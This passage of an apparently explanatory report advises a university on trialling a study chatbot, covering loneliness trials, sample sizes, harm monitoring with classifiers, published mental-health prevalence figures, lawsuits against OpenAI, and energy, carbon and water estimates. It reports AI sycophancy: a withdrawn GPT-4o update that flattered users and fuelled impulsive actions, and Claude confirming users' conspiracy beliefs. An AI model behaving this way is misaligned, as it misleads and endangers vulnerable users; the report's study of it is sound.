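smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

Here n is the number of people in each group who complete the trial. The square root is the typical difference between the two group averages due to chance alone. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. With 500 people per group the smallest detectable effect is 0.18, and with 4,000 it is 0.06.

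The table applies the formula to the trials that lasted at least two weeks. The group sizes are approximate.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest detectable effect | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 91 | 0.41 | Word games | No overall effect |
| UBC | 99 | 0.40 | A journal, or a fellow student | Chatbot no better than the journal; fellow student better |
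| Zhao and colleagues | 250 | 0.25 | One day without AI | Less lonely after 14 days without AI, by 0.10 |
| Fang and colleagues | 327 | 0.22 | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4,000 (planned) | 0.06 | Usual habits | Lonelier and less satisfied |

Zhao and colleagues detected a smaller effect than the formula allows because they surveyed people repeatedly and adjusted for their starting scores, which removes much of the random variation. But they designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3. When a study finds an effect close to the smallest it can detect, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

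The Replika trial found no effect on loneliness and the French trial found an increase, but the table shows that these results are compatible. The Replika trial had 183 participants, so it would probably have missed an increase of 0.10 or even 0.20.

### Why the results differ

Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of a conversation, while most other researchers asked weeks later. A chatbot can cheer someone up every evening and still leave them lonelier by the end of the month if it replaces time with other people. The students who talked to Sam partly fit this pattern, because their mood improved but their loneliness did not.

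The choice of comparison matters nearly as much. A warm chatbot looks good next to a useless one, does about as well as a journal over two weeks, and does worse than a stranger on the same course. These results are consistent, but an organisation could pick whichever one suited its plans. For the university, the right comparison is with what students would otherwise do, which for many is use another chatbot.

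It is harder to tell whether more use does more harm, because none of these trials randomly assigned people to light or heavy use. The MIT usage data are consistent with that idea but can't establish cause. Zhao and colleagues found that people's daily time on ChatGPT made no difference to how much they benefited from giving it up. The benefit was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT over a longer period, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

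Using a chatbot on instruction may also affect people differently from choosing to use one. The French participants had to find something personal to discuss every day, whether or not they had anything on their minds. A student who opens a chatbot at two in the morning because she needs to talk may benefit more, or she may be at greater risk. Trials with instructions show what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot more than they would have chosen to. Observational studies cover people who choose to use one, but can't establish cause.

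Chatbots most likely relieve loneliness briefly but do not reduce it over several weeks, and they may increase it slightly by taking the place of other people. The evidence for brief relief is fairly strong. The evidence for a slight increase comes mainly from two 2026 trials with different designs and weaknesses, and another large trial could change the conclusion.

### What this means for a study assistant

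None of these trials tested a study assistant on students for a whole term. The findings from companion apps apply only loosely, because most students will ask about essays and equations. The finding about giving up AI applies more directly, but it doesn't show what would happen if the university cancelled its plans. Zhao and colleagues blocked every popular AI assistant at once, whereas the university can only withhold its own, and many students would keep using another.

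The trials give some guidance on design. The university should not advertise the chatbot as a remedy for loneliness. It could have the chatbot suggest that students take hard problems to a study group or tutor. It could also pair up first-years who want to message each other, which Li described to 404 Media as a "low tech, simple intervention". In her trial, the students with human partners were also the most likely to keep going after the study ended.

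The British finding about advice matters even if chatbot use doesn't change users' loneliness. If roughly three-quarters of people act on what a chatbot tells them about their health or career, bad advice about medicines or dropping out is likely to have consequences.

### How the university could run its own trial

A new service often can't take everyone at once, so the university could hold a lottery that gives half the students access in September and the other half in January. Everyone gets the tool in the end, and for one term the two halves differ only by chance, apart from their access to the tool.

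Both groups would answer the same short survey before the launch, in the middle of term and at the end of term, on the same dates so that exam nerves affect them equally. The survey would ask about loneliness and time spent with other people. Before the launch, the university would write down which outcome matters most and how it will analyse the answers. Otherwise, with a dozen outcomes to choose from, somebody will probably find one that changed by chance.

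To detect an effect of 0.10, the formula requires 1,568 students per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the university needs to start with 1,960 per group, or 3,920 in all, about a tenth of its students. Using each student's starting score would cut the number who must finish by about half, to 800 per group, if scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for loneliness over a few months.

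The trial needs more students if participants can also use other chatbots. Suppose that 60% of students would use a similar tool whichever group they were in, so that early access changes the behaviour of only 40%. An effect of 0.10 on those students would average 0.04 across the whole group. Detecting that would take 9,800 students per group, or about 5,000 if the analysis adjusts for starting scores, and few universities could get that many survey responses. A trial with 1,568 per group could still detect an effect of 0.25 among the students whose behaviour changed. From a null result, the university could reasonably conclude that early access had probably not caused a large average harm, but it could not conclude that early access had caused no harm.

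Students in the two groups will also mix. If one flatmate has access and the other doesn't, they may share a login, or the second may lose her study partner to the chatbot. Either would make the effect of access harder to measure. The university could reduce this problem by running the lottery for whole tutorial groups instead of individuals, but students in the same tutorial resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students surveyed in each tutorial and ρ measures how alike they are. With 20 students per tutorial and a ρ of 0.02, the number of students needed in each group rises from 1,568 to about 2,160, or 108 tutorials.

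If the university compared whole departments, with 100 surveyed students in each and the same ρ, it would need about 47 departments in each group, more than most universities have. If it opened the service to two departments and compared them with two others, it would learn something about how the launch went but very little about the service's effect on loneliness.

The comparison ends in January, when the second group gets access. After that, the university can only compare students who have had the tool for two terms with students who have had it for one. Delaying the second group's access further would allow a longer comparison but would be harder to justify.

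A trial comparing two versions of the chatbot would be easier to defend, because every student would have access from the start. The university would randomly choose which students get a version that regularly suggests working with other people. The trial wouldn't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot, but it would show whether the suggestions make a difference, which the university could act on.

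### Ethical limits

Making students wait is fair only while nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms them. If the tool improves marks, the January group will be at a disadvantage in its December exams. The university could end the wait before any assessed work is due, but this would shorten the trial. Offering extra tutorials to compensate the waiting group would spoil the comparison, because students also meet people at tutorials.

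Students should be free to refuse the surveys without losing their place in the lottery, and someone other than their own lecturers should invite them to take part. The researchers don't need to read anyone's conversations. Fréget and colleagues ran a trial with more than 12,000 people without collecting any, and relied on participants to count the days they had talked to an AI.

The same-day response to worrying survey answers has to cover both groups. The university should also decide in advance what would make it stop the trial. A small committee from outside the project could review the results halfway through the term and suspend access if the early group was doing clearly worse. The committee would need a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, because each extra look at the data increases the chance of a false alarm.

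The trials largely leave out the people most at risk, partly because some experiments would be unethical. After the French results, it would be hard to justify telling lonely first-years to confide in a chatbot every day for a year, and no ethics committee should let researchers leave suicidal students to an untested chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues kept to a single short conversation with members of the general public, partly for ethical reasons, although the most serious worries concern people in crisis who talk to chatbots intensively. Trials can also be too small to detect rare harms, since a harm that affects one student in 1,000 would appear only once or twice in a group of 1,568.

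## Finding rare harms among people already using the tool

Even a trial that included every student at the university could miss a rare harm. If one student in 1,000 had a serious mental-health crisis in an ordinary term and the chatbot doubled that risk, detecting the increase reliably would take about 47,000 students (23,500 in each group), more than the university's 40,000.

Live monitoring means checking real conversations for signs of trouble while people use the tool. It covers every user, including the suicidal or delusional students whom an ethics committee would keep out of a trial, and it can continue for as long as the chatbot runs. But because it has no comparison group, the university could learn how many students tell the chatbot they are planning suicide, but not whether the chatbot contributed to those plans.

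### How to turn a worry into a number

A worry such as "students might lose touch with reality" is too vague to measure, so researchers first need to define signs that someone could recognise in a transcript. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for ways Anthropic's chatbot Claude might weaken people's control over their beliefs and choices, which they call disempowerment. People's beliefs about reality may become less accurate, their value judgements may stop being their own, or they may act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers rated the potential for each kind of distortion, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could lead to it.

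They used four severity levels. For reality distortion, a conversation is rated "none" if the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. Letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, and endorsing a questionable belief is moderate. Making information up is severe, as is confirming a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user.

The next step is to build a classifier. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest according to written instructions.

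They also compared the models' ratings with those of people. Opus came within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that had any moderate or severe rating. The 95% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the study's best-known results concern only the severe level, and a conversation that a person rates moderate and the model rates severe still counts as a match.

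This check is difficult because the cases are rare. If a detector missed four suicidal students among 24,000 users, a counsellor who read the conversations of 500 unflagged students would almost certainly find none of them. The university would need a test set with many known cases. Its counsellors could write some, although invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones.

Once the classifier works well enough, the university can estimate prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which the sign appears. Nobody has to read a particular student's messages to do this. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool in which AI models summarise conversations and group similar summaries together, so that researchers see only descriptions of the groups. This protects users, but during development the researchers noticed that the descriptions did not always match the underlying conversations.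 They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone was getting worse from week to week.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people showed more than one of these signs, so the percentages can't be added to get a total. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, which would make 0.15% about 1.2 million people.

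OpenAI described these estimates as initial and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new estimates. It raises the figure for weekly users to more than 900 million and announces a feature that will let adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI can notify if the user seems to need support.

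Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the rate for severe value judgement distortion at about 1 in 2,100 and for severe action distortion at about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

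Reality distortion most often came from sycophancy. In some of the severe cases, users described ordinary events, such as a technical fault or a colleague's remark, as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Action distortion typically involved users asking Claude what to say to a partner or relative and sending its draft more or less unchanged. Claude rarely pushed people into either kind of distortion, but went along with what they asked for.

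In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with distortion potential, so the averages understate the risk to the people whom bad advice could harm most.

Some conversations contained evidence that the person had acted. One group of users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back expressing regrets such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found markers that users had acted in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably minimums, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That seems likely, though the classifier may also have counted some people who were happy with what they did.

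To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief continued to rate their conversations highly, presumably because they still believed it. A university that relied on complaints would therefore hear from a student who regrets a text to her boyfriend but not from one who wrongly believes her tutor is spying on her.

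In the same sample, moderate and severe distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether people had started confiding in it more, or whether different people were giving ratings.

### What the rates would mean on campus

The table applies these rates to the university's 24,000 weekly users and 120,000 weekly conversations.

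| Sign | Published rate | At the university each week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 17 students |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 36 students |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | 36 students |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 92 conversations |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 conversations | 57 conversations |
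| Severe action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 conversations | 20 conversations |

The chatbot did not necessarily harm the 36 students in the second row. A student may have been thinking about suicide since before she enrolled, and telling the chatbot may have led her to ring the counselling service. The number could even rise because more students trusted the chatbot enough to tell it. To blame the chatbot, the university would need evidence that fewer students would have been suicidal without it, which a count of signs can't provide.

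Anthropic's measure comes closer to measuring faults in the tool, because the severe rating for reality distortion depends on what the chatbot wrote. Even so, a student may not believe a false answer. The university can use counts of signs in students' messages to decide how many counsellors it needs, and it can report bad replies to the developer.

Weekly figures also do not show how many people are affected over a year. If 36 students showed the sign each week for 40 weeks, the total could be anywhere from 36, if they were the same students every week, to 1,440, if they were different each time. Weekly counts vary by chance too, so with an average of 36, a count of 25 one week and 47 another would not be remarkable.

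### Why a campus may differ

All these rates come from consumer products, and Sharma and colleagues expect theirs to vary substantially between chatbots, partly because different products attract different people. The rate also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. They found moderate or severe distortion potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and Anthropic's summary gives a rate below 1% for education and careers. If students mostly ask about coursework, the university should see fewer than 92 severe cases a week.

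Students may also be more careful about what they tell a chatbot that belongs to their university. A student who asks it for help with statistics may discuss her suicidal thoughts with a public chatbot on her phone instead. The campus count would then be low even though no student was any better off.

Other differences could push the rates up. Many students are living away from home for the first time. They also take exams in the same few weeks, so an annual average could hide a two-week peak in May. Newer models may behave better than those of late 2025, but this would reduce bad replies more than it would reduce suicidal thoughts. The university can use the consumer rates to plan staffing for the first month, and should then replace them with its own rates.

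### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose the university sets up a detector that flags 90% of the students who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a week with 36 such students, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students showing the sign | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Other students | 240 | 23,724 | 23,964 |
| All students | 272 | 23,728 | 24,000 |

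Only 32 of the 272 flags, or 12%, would be right because, as with refusals, harmless cases vastly outnumber real ones. OpenAI compares its own monitoring to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. If students confided in the study assistant only a fifth as often as people do in ChatGPT, there would still be about 246 flags, and fewer than 3% would be right.

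For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%. Some systems may achieve that. Opus gave the severe rating for reality distortion to only 0.076% of conversations, so its false-alarm rate for that rating cannot have been much higher. But a stricter detector usually misses more real cases, and missing a suicidal student is much worse than wrongly flagging a philosophy essay.

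A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. If another model or a trained reader confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the wrong ones, 53 flags would remain, and 29 of them, or 55%, would be correct. But the two checks together would miss seven students instead of four. The gain would also be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, which is likely when both are language models with similar instructions.

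False alarms distort estimates of prevalence as well. The university can correct for them with this formula:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 1.13% of students, and the formula gives (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or about 0.15%, which is correct. But if the detector's true false-alarm rate were 0.9% and the university still believed it was 1%, the formula would give nine students a week instead of 36. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and its announcement does not include the error rates readers would need to judge how far off the figures might be.

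### Who reads the flags

Counting signs of harm and finding the students who show them are separate decisions. The university could use a tool like Clio to count the signs without learning any names. To contact a student, somebody has to know who she is and probably has to read what she wrote.

If a counsellor spent 15 minutes on each of the 272 flags, the work would take 68 hours a week, and about 60 of those hours would go to students who had not shown the sign. A university that can't spare the hours could have the chatbot respond to most flags itself, by showing the counselling service's number and asking whether the student is safe. A false alarm would then take up only a few seconds of the student's time. A person would read the conversation only when the danger seemed immediate. The university could also copy OpenAI by letting students choose someone for it to contact.

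OpenAI has faced lawsuits both for intervening too little and for reviewing too much of what users write. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent. These are allegations, but a university could easily face both complaints. If it switches on a detector and nobody checks the flags over a weekend, it will have to explain why it didn't act on what it knew.

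Monitoring can also harm students when it works as intended. Someone who knows that staff may read her messages might not ask about an abortion, her sexuality or a friend's drug use. A student with nobody else to talk to at two in the morning could lose the one place where she was willing to say how she felt. False alarms, like wrongful refusals, will probably be more common among students whose subjects deal with death and violence. Any record of flags is also a list of students who may be mentally ill. It could leak, or a department might want to see it before sending a trainee nurse on a placement.

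The university can limit these drawbacks by telling students before they first log in what it monitors and who can see it. It should send flags about distress to counsellors, never to the disciplinary office, and quickly delete flags that turn out to be wrong. Before the launch, it could ask students which kinds of monitoring would make them stop using the chatbot for personal questions. If most say they would stop if any person could read their chats, the detector may find fewer suicidal students than a prominently displayed helpline number would help.

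### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows why monitoring has to continue after a model passes its tests. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI reported the following month that its automated tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The problem was obvious within days of the update reaching all users.

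The users' approval fits the ratings of Claude, where people also liked conversations that could mislead them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this preference carries over into training. They used a preference model, a program that scores replies so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones, to score up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply barely changed how common disempowering replies were. So the preference model's scores did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not counteract it either.

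The university would receive updates like this from its supplier, perhaps without notice. Public complaints exposed the problem with GPT-4o, but 24,000 students might not complain enough to reveal a similar one, and a detector might not reveal it quickly. Suppose an update doubled the number of conversations with severe reality distortion potential from 92 to 184 a week. With the same error rates as before, weekly flags would rise from about 1,280 to about 1,360, which could easily be chance. A second week at the higher level would be stronger evidence of a real increase. Rerunning the scripted tests on the day of the update would be faster, provided they tested for sycophancy.

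### The deaths and lawsuits over ChatGPT

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist". It also alleges that OpenAI had documented the themes of his conversations and could have stopped them or sent them for human review, but did neither.

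OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot could refer a boy to a crisis line 100 times and also become the confidant he talked to instead of his parents. A test that graded each reply separately might pass all 100 referrals and miss that reliance.

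In *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them together under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone.

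By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families say it is a defectively designed product, partly because it puts emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law and its stricter standards.

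In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental-health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are allegations, but if they are accurate, the case would be hard for any detector, because dozens of students on a campus might use those words just as often while writing about Aristotle. The lawsuit says that Mathias later asked ChatGPT directly whether he should kill himself. A detector ought to catch that question, but by then the conversations had been going on for some time.

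*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. The ruling does not establish what caused the deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

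In its February update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. It has an interest in saying so, but a complaint does present only one side's evidence. Full conversation records and medical histories may eventually show what part ChatGPT played in some of these deaths, but they won't show how often it contributes to a death. Families can sue only if they find the conversations and a lawyer, so some cases may never reach court. Also, among 900 million weekly users, some people would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

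## Estimating a deployment's energy, carbon and water use

Every prompt to the chatbot uses electricity, but the university can't measure how much because the supplier owns the machines and their meters. The university can count its own prompts, but it needs published figures for the rest of the estimate. Some of these figures differ by a factor of more than 100, largely because the people who produced them counted different things.

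### The calculation

Three formulas give the footprint for a year:

energy = prompts × energy per prompt

carbon = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + a share of the embodied emissions

water = energy used by the computers × cooling water per kWh + total energy × water per kWh to generate it

Carbon intensity is the weight of greenhouse gases released per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Analysts state it in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Embodied emissions are the greenhouse gases released in making the hardware and buildings. If making a server released two tonnes of CO2e and the university's prompts took up a hundredth of its working life, the university's share would be 20 kg.

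The most detailed company figures come from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They work at Google and measured its Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, released 0.03 g of CO2e and consumed 0.26 mL of water. The university's 24 million prompts would therefore need:

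- 24 million × 0.24 Wh = 5.76 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 5,760 kWh;
- 24 million × 0.03 g = 0.72 tonnes of CO2e;
- 24 million × 0.26 mL = 6,240 litres of water.

If 60% of the prompts would have gone to a similar chatbot anyway, the deployment adds only 2.3 MWh of energy use, 0.29 tonnes of CO2e and about 2,500 litres of water. All these totals depend on Google's choices about what to count.

### What the energy figure includes

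A measurement boundary is the list of activities and equipment that an environmental figure covers. Elsworth and colleagues drew theirs around the data centre. They identified every model behind the assistant, including the supporting ones that classify and route prompts, and recorded the power used by the machines running them. They then divided the energy used over at least a day by the number of prompts in the same period.

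Of the 0.24 Wh, the specialised AI chips used 0.14 Wh and the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept in reserve for surges or breakdowns used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02 Wh. Many earlier studies measured only the chips. When the Google team did the same, using its most efficient data centres, the result fell to 0.10 Wh. With that method, the university's estimated total would be 2.4 MWh, although its students' actual electricity use would be unchanged.

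Measured energy use also depends on test conditions. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, of about 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Batching is one likely reason for such gaps. A busy commercial service processes many requests together, which spreads the energy among them, while some benchmarks run one request at a time.

Google left out the training of its models, the internet connection and the student's own laptop. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), attributes 80% to 90% of AI's energy use to inference. The university could use this estimate to include training, which would raise the total from 5.76 MWh to between 6.4 and 7.2 MWh if that share held for this model. The true share depends on how long the supplier keeps the model in service,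 because a model that is replaced sooner answers fewer prompts, and training then makes up more of its total energy use.

The university's own safeguards also use energy. If the university adds a misuse filter, a distress detector and a second model to check the detector's flags, one message from a student may require several models to run. Google's figure includes Google's own supporting models, but no published figure will include the ones the university adds.

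### Why a median gives the wrong total

Elsworth and colleagues calculated Google's median energy per prompt in an unusual way. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. They avoided the mean because a small share of prompts, such as those with very long texts, use a disproportionate amount of energy.

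The median is suitable for describing a typical prompt, but to estimate its total energy use, the university has to multiply its number of prompts by the mean. Suppose nine prompts in ten use 0.24 Wh and the tenth uses 4.8 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.70 Wh, so 24 million prompts would use 16.7 MWh instead of 5.76 MWh. Google has not published its mean, so the 5.76 MWh estimate is probably too low even if the university's students behave exactly like Gemini's users.

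### Local grids and purchased clean power

The same electricity can have two carbon figures. A location-based figure uses the mix of power stations on the grid that supplies the data centre. A market-based figure also credits the company for clean electricity it has bought. In 2024, Google's electricity averaged 345 g of CO2e per kWh by the location-based method and 94 g by the market-based method. Google's figure of 0.03 g of CO2e per prompt is market-based.

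The table applies both figures to the university's 5.76 MWh. It also includes a grid at 400 g per kWh, to represent a supplier in a place with somewhat dirtier power. The last column includes Google's allowance of 0.010 g per prompt, mainly for hardware, which comes to 0.24 tonnes.

| Carbon intensity | Electricity only | With hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 94 g per kWh (Google, after clean-power purchases) | 0.54 tonnes | 0.78 tonnes |
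| 345 g per kWh (Google, local grids) | 2.0 tonnes | 2.2 tonnes |
| 400 g per kWh | 2.3 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |

The top right figure is slightly above 0.72 tonnes because Google rounds its result per prompt down to 0.03 g.

A company can buy solar power in one region and run its machines on gas in another. Defenders of the market-based method can say that such purchases help to pay for wind and solar farms, and that companies would have no reason to make them if the figure ignored them. But the purchases don't change which power stations are running near the data centre when a student sends a prompt at midnight. The university should ask for both figures and use the location-based one to compare suppliers, because differences between market-based figures may mostly reflect the suppliers' contracts.

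### Other companies' figures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons (about 0.32 mL) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say how these figures were calculated or what they covered, so readers cannot tell whether they include idle machines or queries with long uploaded documents.

The French developer Mistral AI published much higher figures. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) describes its life-cycle analysis, which follows a product from the making of its equipment onwards. Mistral reports 1.14 g of CO2e and 45 mL of water for a 400-token response from its assistant, or roughly 300 words. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes.) At those rates, the university's prompts would release 27 tonnes of CO2e and consume 1.08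 million litres of water, which is 38 times Google's figure for carbon and 173 times its figure for water.

Part of the gap between Mistral's and Google's figures comes from method, because Mistral used location-based emissions and included server manufacturing. Using location-based emissions for Google's electricity too raises its figure to about 0.09 g per prompt and cuts the carbon gap from 38 times to about 12. The rest is harder to explain because Mistral gives no energy figure and doesn't divide its water use between factories, power stations and cooling. Its consultants, Carbone 4, report that making the hardware accounts for a significant share of the footprint but that there is little data to measure it precisely.

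Mistral's analysis had outside reviewers and covers more of what the university would want to count. Google's has better measurements but covers less. Neither analysis covers the model the university is about to buy.

Independent benchmarks can compare models on equal terms, but only if outsiders can run the models themselves. AI Energy Score tests models on one type of chip and counts only the chips' electricity. Its results are useful for choosing between two open models, which anyone can download and run, but they can't be used to estimate how much energy a closed commercial service uses in its own data centres.

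*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used in AI inference and recorded what each one included. Estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that describe the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a typical large commercial service, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The energy used for an ordinary short answer is therefore fairly well established, though estimates of its water use vary far more.

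### The 29-millilitre prompt

The United Nations University estimates that generating one AI image uses about 29 mL of water, or two tablespoons, but in June 2026 news outlets reported this as its figure for a ChatGPT prompt. Aczel and colleagues calculate the 29 mL for a typical image that takes 2.9 Wh of electricity, and the official press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), also gives it for a single image. Using it for every prompt would give the university in the example a total of 696,000 litres a year, more than 100 times the total on Google's figure.

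The Free Press Journal is one outlet that applied the 29 mL figure to text. Its article also repeats the UN researchers' estimate that text prompts to ChatGPT account for 3.8 billion litres of water a year, at 2.5 billion prompts a day. That works out to about 4.2 mL per prompt. At 29 mL each, the yearly total would be 26 billion litres.

With the right figure, the university's prompts would consume about 100,000 litres of water a year, still 16 times Google's 6,240 litres. Aczel and colleagues assume 0.42 Wh per text prompt, while Google measured 0.24 Wh, which accounts for a factor of 1.75. The remaining factor of about nine comes from differences in which water each estimate counts.

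Google counts the water its data centres consume in cooling, mostly by evaporation, which averages 1.15 litres for each kWh the computers use. Aczel and colleagues instead count the water needed to generate the electricity, and their global average works out at about 9.9 litres per kWh. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that Google's figure would be far higher if it included the water used by power plants. They are right, but Aczel and colleagues' figure leaves out the cooling water that Google counts.

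The university can add the water used for cooling to the water used for generating electricity, since neither figure includes the other. On Google's energy figure, cooling takes 6,240 litres and generating 5,760 kWh takes about 57,000, for a total of roughly 63,000 litres. The water used for generation depends heavily on the grid. In the United States, where electricity needs at least 43% less water than the global average, it would be 32,000 litres or less. In Brazil, which relies on hydropower, it would be about 165,000 litres, partly because water evaporates from reservoirs. Yet Brazil's electricity has a carbon footprint 77% below the global average, so a university that chose a supplier on carbon alone could end up using more water.

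The two kinds of water are still worth counting separately, because cooling water usually comes from the area around the data centre, where residents may be short of it, while the power station may be far away on another river. Google's 1.15 litres is also an average across many sites. The company plans to use air cooling at new data centres in the driest places, so cooling water use there should fall towards zero, but an older site in a dry region could use much more than the average.

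The next table puts the main figures for ordinary text prompts side by side, scaled to the university's year.

| Source | Energy | Carbon | Water | What the water figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 5.76 MWh | 0.72 tonnes | 6,240 litres | Cooling |
| Altman | 8.2 MWh | Not given | 7,700 litres | Not stated |
| Aczel and colleagues | 10.1 MWh | 4.2 tonnes | 100,000 litres | Electricity generation |
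| Mistral AI | Not given | 27 tonnes | 1.08 million litres | Electricity, cooling and manufacturing |

### Reasoning, documents, agents and video

These figures are all for fairly simple text answers, and a study assistant may do much more. Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. According to Fortune (2025), AI Energy Score's researchers tested 40 open models and found that reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses 4.7 Wh, 14 times as much as a short chat answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind that figure come from a single modelling study.

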